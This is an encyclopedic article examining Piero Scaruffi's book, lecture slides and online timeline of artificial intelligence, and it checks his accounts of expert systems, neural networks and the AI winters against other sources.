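# Piero Scaruffi's histories and timelines of artificial intelligence

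## What has Piero Scaruffi written about the history of AI?

Piero Scaruffi (born 1955) is an Italian-American software engineer, critic and cultural historian who has written about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1980s. His two main histories of the field are a timeline and a book. *A Timeline of Artificial Intelligence*, which he keeps on his personal website, lists dated events by decade. *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2016) combines a narrative history with an argument that machines of superhuman intelligence will not arrive any time soon. He has written 30 books, on subjects from rock music to AI, according to *piero scaruffi*, a profile by Leonardo/ISAST. He once sat on the board of that organisation, which promotes exchange between art and science.

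Scaruffi divides AI into two schools. One of them, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as symbols and reasons over them by explicit rules, often those of logic. Its main commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to one narrow field, such as medical diagnosis. In the expanded edition of the book, Scaruffi (2018) describes an expert system as having a "knowledge base", which holds what the specialists know, and an "inference engine", which draws conclusions from that knowledge. Each conclusion follows by logical steps, so a user can trace the reasons for it. The program is useless outside its own field. Scaruffi also calls such a program a "knowledge-based system", and his description agrees with the one in AI100 (2021), a Stanford study of the field, which defines expert systems as "knowledge repositories tailored for specialized domains".

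The other school, also called connectionism, builds neural networks, which are programs of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Both schools have gone through AI winters, periods when funding for AI and interest in it fall after disappointed expectations. The Singularity, the main target of Scaruffi's book, is a supposed future point at which machines surpass human intelligence and humans can no longer understand or control them. Scaruffi credits the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil with popularizing the idea.

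### From Olivetti to the history of AI

Scaruffi came to AI through mathematics and software. His résumé, *PIERO SCARUFFI*, lists a 1980 degree in mathematics from the University of Turin, with a concentration in general relativity and a thesis on quarks. He joined Olivetti, the Italian computer manufacturer, in 1982 and worked on user interfaces, operating systems and e-mail. According to *Piero Scaruffi's academic Biography*, he moved to California in 1983 and founded Olivetti's Artificial Intelligence Center in 1985. The centre had sites in Ivrea, Olivetti's home town, and Cupertino, in Silicon Valley. By his own count, he managed 62 engineers, who worked on expert systems, neural networks and programs that process human language, partly in joint projects with Yale, Caltech and Stanford.

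Scaruffi was active in the field during the boom years of expert systems. *My history before the Web* collects papers and talks of his, including one for the conference "Expert Systems 88" in Detroit and another, a month later, for a conference on expert systems in production planning. Six Italian newspapers quoted him on AI in August 1987 alone. From 1999 to 2003, long after the boom, he worked for Intellicorp, a Silicon Valley company that sold expert-system technology.

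Nearly all of this comes from Scaruffi's own pages, which disagree slightly. His résumé and lecture slides list him as head of the Olivetti centre from 1985 to 1995, while *My history before the Web* has him there until 1991. The difference matters little for his standing as a witness, because on either account he saw from the inside what companies expected of AI in the second half of the 1980s. For the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, which supply many of his best stories, he depends on documents and other people's accounts.

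In the preface to the book, Scaruffi calls himself "a historian, not a futurist". He also states his thesis there, that "(real) progress in (real) Artificial Intelligence" has been negligible since the field began, so he is open about having a case to make.

### The book, its editions and the slides

The book's editions differ a great deal, so citations should give the year. Scaruffi explains on his website that he began writing it in September 2013 and that the first edition came out that year as *Demystifying Machine Intelligence*. The revision he finished in June 2016 took the present title, and a much larger edition followed in April 2018. Scaruffi (2019) offers a further update as the "2019 edition" and warns buyers that its 500 pages contain a "lengthy (and frequently boring)" history of AI. Chinese editions appeared in 2017 and 2020.

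The history grew more than any other part of the book between 2016 and 2018. In 2016 Scaruffi told it in three short parts, all within the first forty or so pages. The 2018 table of contents lists a prequel and nine numbered parts. The chapters he labels as new include those on the symbolic school, the connectionists, the boom of expert systems, the failure of machine translation and the approach of the first AI winter. He has put free excerpts from these chapters on his website. He therefore wrote his fullest account of the expert-system boom three decades after he took part in it.

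The chapter on the field's beginnings is fairly typical of his method. In the timeline, the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name gets a single line. In the book, Scaruffi names the four men who signed the proposal (John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester) and reports that only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for the whole two months. Scaruffi argues that McCarthy did not need a new term, because the mathematician Norbert Wiener had already named a similar field "cybernetics", but that he wanted to distinguish a discipline based on mathematical logic rather than engineering. On this reading, neural networks belong historically to cybernetics and are called AI only because McCarthy's term stuck. A long paragraph then covers other events of the time, mentioning Samuel Beckett, Chuck Berry, Miles Davis and Marilyn Monroe. This material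 does not explain anything about AI, and Scaruffi does not claim that it does, but he likes to set technical events among cultural ones.

Scaruffi also gives three motives for trying to build intelligent machines. Scientists were curious whether the universal computing machine that Alan Turing described in 1936 could behave like a person. Businesses wanted automation, as they had long before computers. The last motive, which reflects his former profession, was idealistic: an expert system that reproduced the knowledge of the world's best doctor could serve rich and poor everywhere, at any hour, for free.

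Scaruffi (2017) gives a shorter version of the history in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a set of slides for a two-hour lecture. The slides open with a section called "An Alternative and Wildly Biased History of A.I." He groups the events by school rather than by year and gives the setbacks their own slides, headed "The Neural Network Winter" and "Symbolic A.I. Winters". He added to the slides after the date on the cover, since they include a fatal accident with an Uber car in Arizona in 2018.

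### The timeline

Scaruffi introduces the timeline as an appendix to his bibliography on the mind, and he printed an earlier, five-page version at the back of the 2016 book. That version starts in 1935, the year he gives for the logician Alonzo Church's proof of a limit on what logic can decide, and ends in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Se-dol.

Nearly every entry is one line long, usually with a year, a person's name in the possessive and the name of a thing, as in "2013: Tomas Mikolov's Word2vec". That entry does not explain that Word2vec turns words into lists of numbers. By contrast, the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History* has a paragraph on the 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified mathematical neuron, and it explains why the paper mattered to later research. Scaruffi gives the authors, the phrase "binary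 neuron" and the title. He refers readers to his book for the rest and says it explains all the events on the list, but the 2019 edition cannot explain the 19 entries dated 2020 or later.

His selection for the early decades is broad, covering programs and computers as well as works of linguistics and philosophy such as Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He also includes criticism of AI, such as Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), James Lighthill's sceptical report for the British government (1973) and John Searle's "Chinese Room" argument against machine understanding (1980). He occasionally passes judgement, most bluntly in the entry for 1969, where Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* is said to "kill neural networks". About half of his 26 entries for 2000 to 2009 concern robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and a driverless car.

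On the web page for the 2010s, the focus shifts to neural networks. The page has 81 entries and, despite its title, continues to 2025, ending with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The coverage is uneven, with 14 entries for 2014, ten of them for particular neural networks or papers about them, but only two each for 2020 and 2022. The page includes OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT but not GPT-4. Chinese work gets more attention than in many Western lists, with entries for Baidu, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot Xiaoice and two Alibaba models. The only book on the page is Scaruffi's own. He lists it under 2013 with the title he gave it in 2016, and he must have added the entry later, since the 2016 appendix does not include it.

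Scaruffi made other late additions too. The printed appendix has 18 entries for 2010 to 2016, and the web page has 48. He dropped two papers from 2010 and added 32 lines, including Word2vec (2013), generative adversarial networks (2014), in which two networks train against each other to produce convincing images, and diffusion models (2015), the technique behind many later image generators. All of these existed when he finished the 2016 edition, but he either did not know of them or did not think them important enough to list. The web page therefore shows the decade as it looked in hindsight, and the printed appendix is better evidence of what a well-informed observer considered important in mid-2016.

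The omissions bear more directly on Scaruffi's larger argument. The appendix lists Xcon, an expert system for configuring products, and the founding of Intellicorp under 1980, and Japan's Fifth Generation project under 1982. It doesn't record the end of the expert-system boom, though Scaruffi worked through it. It also leaves out the 1966 ALPAC report, which led to cuts in American funding for machine translation, and the famous failed predictions of the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s. The slides include both, and the predictions also appear in the book, where Scaruffi calls the early discipline "a tragicomedy of exaggerations and misunderstandings". Someone who read only the timeline would see a fairly steady series of inventions, with an occasional critic, and would have trouble guessing that Scaruffi thinks real progress has been negligible.

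There is also almost nothing about the dangers of AI. The 2010s page has one entry on a public warning about AI, a 2015 open letter in which more than 1,000 scientists called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons". In the slides, however, Scaruffi mentions the 2017 Asilomar conference, under the heading "Danger of A.I.", and two deaths in accidents with self-driving cars.

### Errors and disagreements

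Scaruffi compiled the timeline alone, and it contains minor errors, as one would expect. In the 2016 appendix he lists a 1988 paper by Fred Jelinek's team at IBM twice and puts two events of 1958 after events of 1959. He also names the co-author of Hava Siegelmann's 1992 work on neural networks as "Eduardo Israel", while the slides and the same book's index give the name as Eduardo Sontag.

His dates also differ from one work to another. He dates Xcon to 1980 in the appendix and to 1978 in the 2018 chapter on expert systems. The appendix dates Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, a method for reasoning with probabilities, to 1982 and Honda's walking robot Asimo to 2005, while the slides give 1985 and 2000. Some differing dates can both be right. The appendix lists Arthur Samuel's checkers program under 1959, the year of Samuel's best-known paper about it, while the book says Samuel wrote the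 program in 1955. Scaruffi never states whether a year in the timeline refers to invention, first demonstration or publication, so a gap of two or three years between entries proves little about who came first.

In the appendix, Scaruffi describes Intellicorp, a company he later joined and had left by the time he wrote the entry, as "the first major start-up for Artificial Intelligence". In the longer account, he dates the first AI start-ups to 1975, five years before Intellicorp. These were Nestor, which developed neural networks, and Artificial Intelligence Corp, which made programs that accepted questions in ordinary language. He lists Intellicorp there with Teknowledge as one of the first major start-ups for expert systems. The two accounts don't contradict each other outright, because the appendix entry is limited to "major" start-ups. The later version is still the better one to use,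 and Scaruffi mentions there that he worked for Intellicorp.

Scaruffi's entries for 2010 and 2014 make large claims in few words, and he gives no source for either. He writes that in 2010 the New York stock market "is shut down" after automated trading destroyed a trillion dollars within seconds. The cause, size and speed of the crash, and the exchange's response, would each need their own evidence. For 2014, he writes that Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. He does not mention how many judges it had to convince or how long they talked to it, which is surprising because his book has a chapter called "Demystifying the Turing Test".

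The remaining claim concerns AlexNet, the image-recognition network with which Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed the strength of deep learning in 2012. Scaruffi writes that it processed 200 billion images during training, which looks far too high. At a thousand images a second, that would have taken more than six years, and ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind that year's advances, had existed only since 2009. Scaruffi has revised this line since 2016 to add Hinton's name, but he has not changed the number.

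## How does he explain the fortunes of symbolic AI and neural networks?

In Scaruffi's account, symbolic AI uses mathematical logic to imitate the human mind, while neural networks imitate the structure of the brain. Symbolic AI dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s, and neural networks have dominated it since about 2012. He thinks the balance shifted mainly because computers became fast and cheap, and much less because of better ideas.

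He compares the two approaches to ways of solving a crime. One is to hire the smartest detective in the world, who uses experience and logic to work out who did it. Another is to put surveillance cameras all over the area and search the tapes for suspicious behaviour. Both may lead to the same culprit, but the first method depends on reasoning and the second on data. The comparison suits his argument about prices, since cameras become the better choice once they are cheap enough. But it leaves out learning, because a neural network improves as people show it labelled examples, while a camera never gets better at spotting burglars.

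Scaruffi holds that McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" marked a break with Wiener's cybernetics, the older field that included neural networks. This view gives symbolic AI and neural networks separate origins. He adds that Wiener was absent from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop because its organizers meant it as a reaction against cybernetics. But the two schools were not fully separate then. The funding proposal for the workshop listed "neuron nets" as an area of interest, according to *Between the Booms* in *Communications of the ACM*, and Minsky owed his invitation to his early work on them. Scaruffi himself writes that Rochester was experimenting with neural networks at IBM and that McCulloch, co-author of the 1943 paper on the mathematical neuron, attended the workshop.

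Symbolic researchers seem to have pushed neural networks out of AI later. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that by the 1980s the major textbooks covered only symbolic methods, and that Elaine Rich's, published in 1983, dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Scaruffi's reading therefore fits the AI of the early 1980s better than it fits the meeting that named the field.

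### From theorems to expert systems

Symbolic AI begins with Logic Theorist (1956), a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. One of its proofs differed from Russell's, and Scaruffi calls the resulting submission to a logic journal the first paper with a computer program as co-author.

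He gives more weight to McCarthy's "Programs with Common Sense" (1958), which he considers probably the first breakthrough of this school. McCarthy saw that machines would easily outdo people at repetitive calculation, but that intelligence also requires common sense, which comes from knowledge of the world. Researchers then had to find a way to write down this knowledge so that a computer could reason with it, a problem they called knowledge representation.

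Scaruffi says McCarthy wrote the article at Stanford, but further down the same page he says McCarthy was "still at MIT" in 1958, when he invented the programming language Lisp. The second version is right. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a study of the AI companies of the 1980s, dates McCarthy's move to Stanford to 1962. The error credits Stanford with an idea that came from MIT, but it does not affect Scaruffi's argument.

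Edward Feigenbaum's Dendral (1965), which really did come from Stanford, gave up general knowledge for depth in one field. It worked out the likely structure of a chemical compound from its formula and laboratory measurements. Mycin (1972), also from Stanford, helped doctors choose antibiotics, and one of its rules, which Phillips gives in plain English, shows how an expert system works. Suppose that

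- the patient has meningitis,
- the stained culture shows no organisms,
- the infection may be bacterial, and
- the patient has serious burns.

Then there is "suggestive evidence" that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is one of the causes.

This rule belongs to the knowledge base. The inference engine contains only a procedure for using rules, with no medical knowledge. It can start with a possible cause, here *Pseudomonas*, find rules that would point to it and check their conditions. It settles some conditions by asking the doctor, for example whether the patient has burns. Others, such as whether the infection may be bacterial, can be conclusions of further rules, which the engine checks first. If all four conditions hold, it records the conclusion. This method is called backward chaining. In forward chaining, the engine starts with the known facts and applies every rule they satisfy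 until nothing new follows.

Because all the medical knowledge was in the rules, Feigenbaum's group could remove them and keep the engine that applied them. The result, Emycin, was a "shell" that people could fill with rules from another field. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it.

Scaruffi slightly oversimplifies expert systems. He writes that they rest on a logic in which every statement is either true or false, but Mycin's rule yields only "suggestive evidence". According to Communications of the ACM, some expert systems used rather arbitrary rules to calculate a degree of confidence in their conclusions. He also calls the contents of the knowledge base "common sense" knowledge, but a link between burns and *Pseudomonas* is specialist knowledge, and the lack of common sense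 later became one of the main complaints about expert systems.

The most famous commercial success was Xcon, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned customers' orders into detailed configurations for the factory. The first version had 480 rules. According to Communications of the ACM, DEC said that Xcon and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Scaruffi credits the spread of expert systems in business largely to new ways of representing knowledge. One was Roger Schank's "script", which describes a familiar situation, such as a meal in a restaurant, as a sequence of actions and a set of roles, so a program can predict what comes next.

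Scaruffi dates both Intellicorp and Teknowledge, which Feigenbaum co-founded, to 1980. Phillips dates Teknowledge to 1981 and a competitor, Inference, to 1979. Intellicorp started in 1980 under another name, selling software for genetic engineering, and didn't release its general-purpose shell until the end of 1983. The commercial boom therefore came somewhat later than Scaruffi's date suggests.

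### Why expert systems declined

Scaruffi gives several reasons for the decline of expert systems. Human experts "were not terribly excited" about helping to build clones of themselves, and the clones were narrow and not very reliable. Finally, the World Wide Web made expert systems unnecessary, because thousands of real experts posted free answers that a search engine could find.

The reluctance of experts is hard to confirm. At a meeting of the field's pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Peter Hart, co-founder of the expert-system company Syntelligence, said that interviews with clients' experts "worked great" and that the best experts went on to refine the system themselves. Feigenbaum recalled at the same meeting that the chemical company DuPont had taught its chemists to build their own systems on cheap personal computers. Both men had a stake in the successes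 they described. But Phillips, who had none, also puts the difficulty elsewhere, in finding experts who could express what they knew in a form that a programmer could use.

The unreliability and narrow scope of expert systems are much the same problem. Within its field, Mycin recommended antibiotics about as accurately as a physician. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes expert systems as "brittle", meaning that their results became unreliable at or beyond the edge of their knowledge. Doug Lenat, who has spent decades trying to supply the missing common sense, told the pioneers' meeting that it includes knowing that someone who owns a shirt also owns its buttons. In 1983 his group estimated that a computer would need about a million such rules. By his own account, that estimate was ten times too low.

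The Web came too late to have caused the slump. Phillips reports that many of the AI companies were in trouble by early 1987. Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million, Palladian closed in May 1989 after spending more than $20 million of investors' money, and Intellicorp made its last profit in 1989. The Web opened to the public in 1991, and Scaruffi himself gives 1998 as the date of the paper that introduced Google, about a decade after the slump began.

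A search engine could not have done the work of most commercial expert systems. It could not configure a computer for DEC, or decide whether American Express should approve a purchase, as a system built by Inference did. Companies kept using rules for such work in the 1990s and called them "business logic". The Web did compete with systems that would have advised the public, such as the free electronic doctor in Scaruffi's account of the idealistic motive for building them, but expert-system companies did not depend on those for their income.

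Feigenbaum blamed "hubris". He told the meeting that the companies thought their software was hard to duplicate and were charging around $20,000 for it when a rival released a $99 PC program that did the same thing. Phillips adds that they wrote their products in Lisp, which few corporate computer departments used, and sold tools to customers who lacked the skill to build anything with them. Maintenance was also expensive. According to Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989, which few other companies could afford.

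Two of these causes, the cheap PC programs and the cheap general-purpose machines that overtook the specialized Lisp computers, fit Scaruffi's wider theory much better than the Web does. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the cheap computers that replaced expert systems later gave neural networks the computing power they needed. Had Scaruffi applied his own argument about falling prices to the expert-system companies, his explanation would have fit the dates.

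### From the Perceptron to AlexNet

Scaruffi's neural network pioneers include Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced the Perceptron in 1957. The machine version had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to Communications of the ACM. Training strengthened or weakened the connections until the outputs fitted the examples. A network with only one layer of adjustable weights could recognize a limited range of patterns, as Minsky and Papert showed in *Perceptrons*. Extra layers removed the limit but raised the question of which connections to change when the answer was wrong.

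Scaruffi credits the Caltech physicist John Hopfield with rescuing the field in 1982. Hopfield noticed that a network of simple units resembles a large collection of particles, so researchers could borrow the mathematics of statistical physics. Geoffrey Hinton and Terry Sejnowski built on this in 1983 with the Boltzmann machine. Its units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that follow a physics formula for how likely a system is to be in a particular state. Training adjusts the connections until the network tends to produce patterns that resemble the data.

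Backpropagation is a method for working out which connections to change. It measures the error at the output, works backward through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed, and changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Scaruffi dates the method to 1974 in the book and to both 1960 and 1986 in the slides. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made it widely known in 1986.

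A separate line of work began with research on the visual system of cats, which Kunihiko Fukushima used in 1980 to design the first convolutional network. This kind of network applies the same small filters across a whole image and passes the results to further layers. In 1989 Yann LeCun used backpropagation to train one to read handwritten numbers. Scaruffi explains the layers with a party game in which one friend describes a picture vaguely and each of the others passes on a more specific description, until the last one says "zebra". The analogy is helpful, but he also writes that the layers go from large features to smaller ones, which is backwards. The first layers detect small details such as edges, and later ones combine them into larger shapes.

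In 2006 Hinton found a fast way to train networks with many layers. He stacked simplified Boltzmann machines and used the features found by one as training data for the next. AlexNet followed in 2012. Scaruffi inflates the number of its training images to 200 billion. The book explains this figure as 1.2 million pictures plus "thousands" of variants of each, but these do not add up to 200 billion.

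### Cheap computing and large datasets

Scaruffi names many researchers in this history, but writes that "the fundamental contribution came from Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but he uses the term for the growing speed and falling price of computers in general. He argues that sophisticated logic was a way of coping with slow and expensive machines. He asks readers to imagine that cars, drivers and gasoline cost almost nothing and that the goods were free. A company wouldn't bother to plan a delivery route, because it could send out many copies of each parcel and count on one arriving in time. Similarly, researchers with thousands of processors can let a fairly simple program run for months. Scaruffi regrets this because it gives them less reason to look for new ideas.

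In the slides, Scaruffi adds data to his explanation of why deep learning took until 2012. He lists "the training datasets" first, calling them "unsung heroes", and "the computational power" second. Elsewhere he suggests that the real turning point came in 2009 and 2010, when Andrew Ng and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed what neural networks could do on graphics processors, which carry out many calculations at once.

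Scaruffi is right that the networks of the 1980s could not have been scaled up on the computers of the time. But faster computers in 1969 would not have given researchers a way to train a network with several layers. Scaruffi himself credits an idea when he writes of deep learning that "it was really the convolutional approach that made the difference". His theory also has trouble explaining the results of competitions. All the teams in the 2012 ImageNet contest had the same training pictures, and AlexNet still beat programs that specialists had refined for years. In 2009 Hinton and two students took only months to match a speech-transcription system that Microsoft had been developing for more than a decade, and they presumably had no better computers than Microsoft did. Cheap computing and large datasets are a better explanation of when neural networks succeeded than of why neural networks,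 rather than some other method, made the best use of those resources.

Scaruffi's most striking evidence is a list in the slides, headed "The Curse of the Large Dataset", that pairs datasets with the successes that followed them:

| Dataset | Breakthrough |
|---|---|
| 1991: 700,000 chess games | 1997: Deep Blue beats the world chess champion |
| 2009: ImageNet | 2012: large improvement in image recognition |
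| 2013: Atari games | 2015: DeepMind's program plays video games |
| 2016: 150,000 games of Go | 2017: AlphaGo beats the world's best Go player |

Only the ImageNet pair fits well. Deep Blue had records of past games, but it won mainly by searching enormous numbers of possible moves. The Atari "dataset" is a set of games for programs to play, and DeepMind's program generated its own training data by playing them. Whether the Go pair fits depends on which match one counts. AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol in March 2016, the year Scaruffi gives for the dataset. The 2017 date refers to its win over Ke Jie, as Math Scholar's *AI's tortuous history* records.

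He also chose the pairs with hindsight. Another slide lists twelve datasets, most with no breakthrough attached. One of them, the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, appears under 1999, ten years after LeCun's network learned to read such digits. Data mattered there too, since LeCun's group had used examples from the US Postal Service, but MNIST came too late to be paired with that breakthrough.

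AlphaGo Zero is the clearest counterexample. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented it as a step towards programs that outperform people "with no human input". It learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. After three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0 and used less computing power, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. Self-play does produce a large dataset, as Scaruffi could reply, but it works only where a program can generate and score its own practice, as in Go. The better result with less computing came from a better method. Scaruffi was still adding to the slides in 2018, after AlphaGo Zero appeared, but the list stops at the win over Ke Jie.

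### Successes without neural networks

Scaruffi also points out that most of the famous successes between the two booms did not use neural networks. He names Ernst Dickmanns's self-driving car, which covered more than 1,000 kilometres near Paris in 1994, as well as Deep Blue (1997), Google's search engine (1998) and IBM's Watson, which appeared on a television quiz show in 2011. The slides also include Stanley, the driverless car that won an American desert race in 2005. These examples are a useful correction to histories that treat everything after 1986 as preparation for deep learning.

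Scaruffi's account holds for the headlines, as he says, but less well for ordinary business. From 1996 the company NCR sold cheque-reading machines that used neural networks from Bell Labs, where LeCun worked. Several of the successes also fit neither of his schools, symbolic AI and neural networks. Watson looked for phrases in its documents that were statistically similar to the question, so it neither reasoned from experts' rules nor imitated the brain. Neither did the speech-recognition programs that Fred Jelinek's team at IBM began to develop in the 1970s. According to Communications of the ACM, the team gave up on linguistic rules and used large amounts of text to estimate which word was likely to come next, including 100 million words of legal documents left over from an antitrust case. This work is much better evidence for Scaruffi's point about data than Deep Blue is, and it is older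 than anything on his list.

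## What does he say caused the AI winters, and is his record accurate?

Scaruffi mainly blames exaggeration for the AI winters. In "Steps toward the A.I. Winter", a one-page chapter of the book, he lists nine events and ends with a saying, which he credits to Saint Bonaventure, that the higher a monkey climbs, the more it shows its behind. Most of the entries are roughly right, but he attributes one famous quotation to the wrong person, does not mention that another is disputed, and twice writes that a publication "kills" a field that survived.

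| Year | Event on Scaruffi's list | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Press report on Rosenblatt's Perceptron | Promise |
| 1958 | Bar-Hillel's "proof" against machine translation | Negative finding |
| 1965 | Simon's forecast that machines will do all human work | Promise |
| 1966 | ALPAC Report on machine translation | Review for funders |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* | Negative finding |
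| 1970 | Minsky's forecast in *Life* magazine | Promise |
| 1972 | Karp's paper on hard computing problems | Negative finding |
| 1973 | Lighthill Report on British AI | Review for funders |
| 1980s | Alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project | Exaggerated threat |

Scaruffi lists the events by date rather than by type. He attributes an effect to only three: the ALPAC Report, *Perceptrons* and the Lighthill Report. He only implies the rest of the explanation, which is that researchers promised too much, the problems turned out to be harder than expected, and sponsors withdrew.

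The failure of Simon's and Minsky's forecasts can't have prompted the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, because neither forecast had failed when the reports appeared. Simon's ran until 1985, and the earliest date in Minsky's was 1973. The promises could still have done harm by setting a standard that nobody could meet. Lighthill complained that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

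Scaruffi's list also doesn't explain why promises mattered so much to AI. The historian Thomas Haigh offers an explanation in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Early AI depended on a few laboratories with expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell, so its leaders had to keep persuading a handful of government sponsors that a spectacular success was close.

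### What Rosenblatt, Simon and Minsky promised

According to Scaruffi, Rosenblatt told a press conference in July 1958 that the Perceptron was the embryo of a computer that the US Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The words are from a *New York Times* reporter's account of what the Navy had revealed and what it expected, not from Rosenblatt. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the original sentence. Scaruffi changed its beginning so that Rosenblatt seems to be speaking, and left the Navy in brackets.

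But Rosenblatt also made large claims. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes to him the claim that it would be possible to build conscious brains that "could reproduce themselves on an assembly line". In his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming "birth" of a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Rosenblatt (1961) later blamed the newspapers in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and insisted that a perceptron was first of all a model of the brain. Scaruffi therefore names the wrong speaker but is right that the announcement was exaggerated, and Rosenblatt shares the blame with the Navy and the press.

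Simon forecast in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. He had been saying much the same since at least 1960. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that Simon predicted that year that machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function of an organization in "much less than 25 years". In the slides, Scaruffi also includes Simon's 1957 declaration that machines that think, learn and create already existed. This was a claim about the present, and whether it was false depends on what Simon meant by thinking.

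Minsky's forecast comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Scaruffi correctly copies the prediction that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. He does not mention that Minsky later said he had been misquoted. There is some reason to doubt the reporter, who calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggests that the robot, with the right equipment, could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth.

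However, Darrach also checked the forecast with other researchers. Many found it too optimistic, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but all of them expected such a machine. So even if Minsky never gave those numbers, Scaruffi is right about the mood of the time. He would have done better to quote more of the article, because Minsky goes on to predict that the machine would educate itself to "genius level" within months, which is close to the idea of the Singularity that Scaruffi sets out to refute in the book.

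### Translation, hard problems and Lighthill

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, had worked on machine translation. The best-known version of his argument, published in 1960, was directed against translation that is both fully automatic and of high quality. He did not object to machines that helped human translators. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" must mean a playpen, because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a program would need an encyclopedia's worth of such knowledge, and he thought it absurd to expect anyone to supply it. Scaruffi puts "proof" in quotation marks, presumably because he doubts it, but he omits the qualifications "fully automatic" and "high quality", which makes the argument seem much broader than it was.

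The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored the ALPAC committee to assess practical progress in machine translation. The committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Haigh confirms that American funding then dried up, so this is the best-supported causal claim on Scaruffi's list. But it concerns only one application, and AI was otherwise well funded in the 1960s.

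Richard Karp's 1972 paper, a work in the theory of computation, showed that a fast method for any one of 21 well-known problems, several of them important for planning and scheduling, would give a fast method for all of them. Scaruffi writes that such problems can "probably" be solved only in exponential time, meaning that the work multiplies with each small increase in the size of the problem. He was wise to include "probably", because in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that one of these problems, 3-SAT, needs exponential time. Whether any of them has a truly fast solution, the question known as P versus NP, remains open.

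Karp's result did matter to AI. According to Haigh, researchers who applied this kind of analysis found that most of their key problems were at least as hard as Karp's, which ended hopes of an ingenious general method. Researchers learned from it what to expect from their programs, but Scaruffi offers no evidence that it influenced any sponsor.

Scaruffi may have partly reversed cause and effect in his account of the Lighthill Report. Haigh writes that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he objected to ambitious attempts to combine the two in a new science of machine intelligence.

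The report badly damaged British AI, but "kills" is too strong. In 1975 and 1976 the same council supported Austin Tate of the University of Edinburgh and his colleagues while they wrote Nonlin, a program that drew up plans of action. In his chapter on expert systems, Scaruffi uses the weaker phrase "pretty much killed" and adds that the AI boom hardly spread beyond the United States. The Olivetti centre he managed had a site in Ivrea, Italy, which is evidence against the second claim.

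### Did *Perceptrons* kill neural networks?

In the slides, Scaruffi separates "The Neural Network Winter" from the "Symbolic A.I. Winters". This improves on the single list in the book, because the two schools did not decline together. Neural networks lost support in the late 1960s, while symbolic AI was taking over the field. Merging the two winters can lead to the view, which Triple Ampersand (2020) reports, that *Perceptrons* led to "a decade-and-a-half absence of AI research". But Dendral's successors, Mycin and the first expert-system companies all date from those years. Scaruffi is careless about the sorting, however, and puts the 1958 announcement of the Perceptron, a neural network, under the symbolic winters.

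He lists *Perceptrons* and Noam Chomsky's 1971 article against the psychologist B. F. Skinner as causes of the neural network winter. He does not explain the connection with Skinner, but training a network by correcting its responses resembles Skinner's view that people and animals learn from reward and punishment. Scaruffi then asks why nobody answered Minsky and Papert, and points to the deaths of Walter Pitts in May 1969, Warren McCulloch that September and Rosenblatt in 1971. Their deaths partly explain the years that followed, when the school had lost its best-known advocate, but not the first reaction to the book, because Rosenblatt lived for about two years after it came out.

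Minsky and Papert had proved that the simplest perceptrons could not handle certain tasks, such as telling whether a figure is in one piece or whether the number of dots in a picture is odd. They also suspected, without proof, that adding layers would be "sterile", but the later success of networks with many layers proved them wrong.

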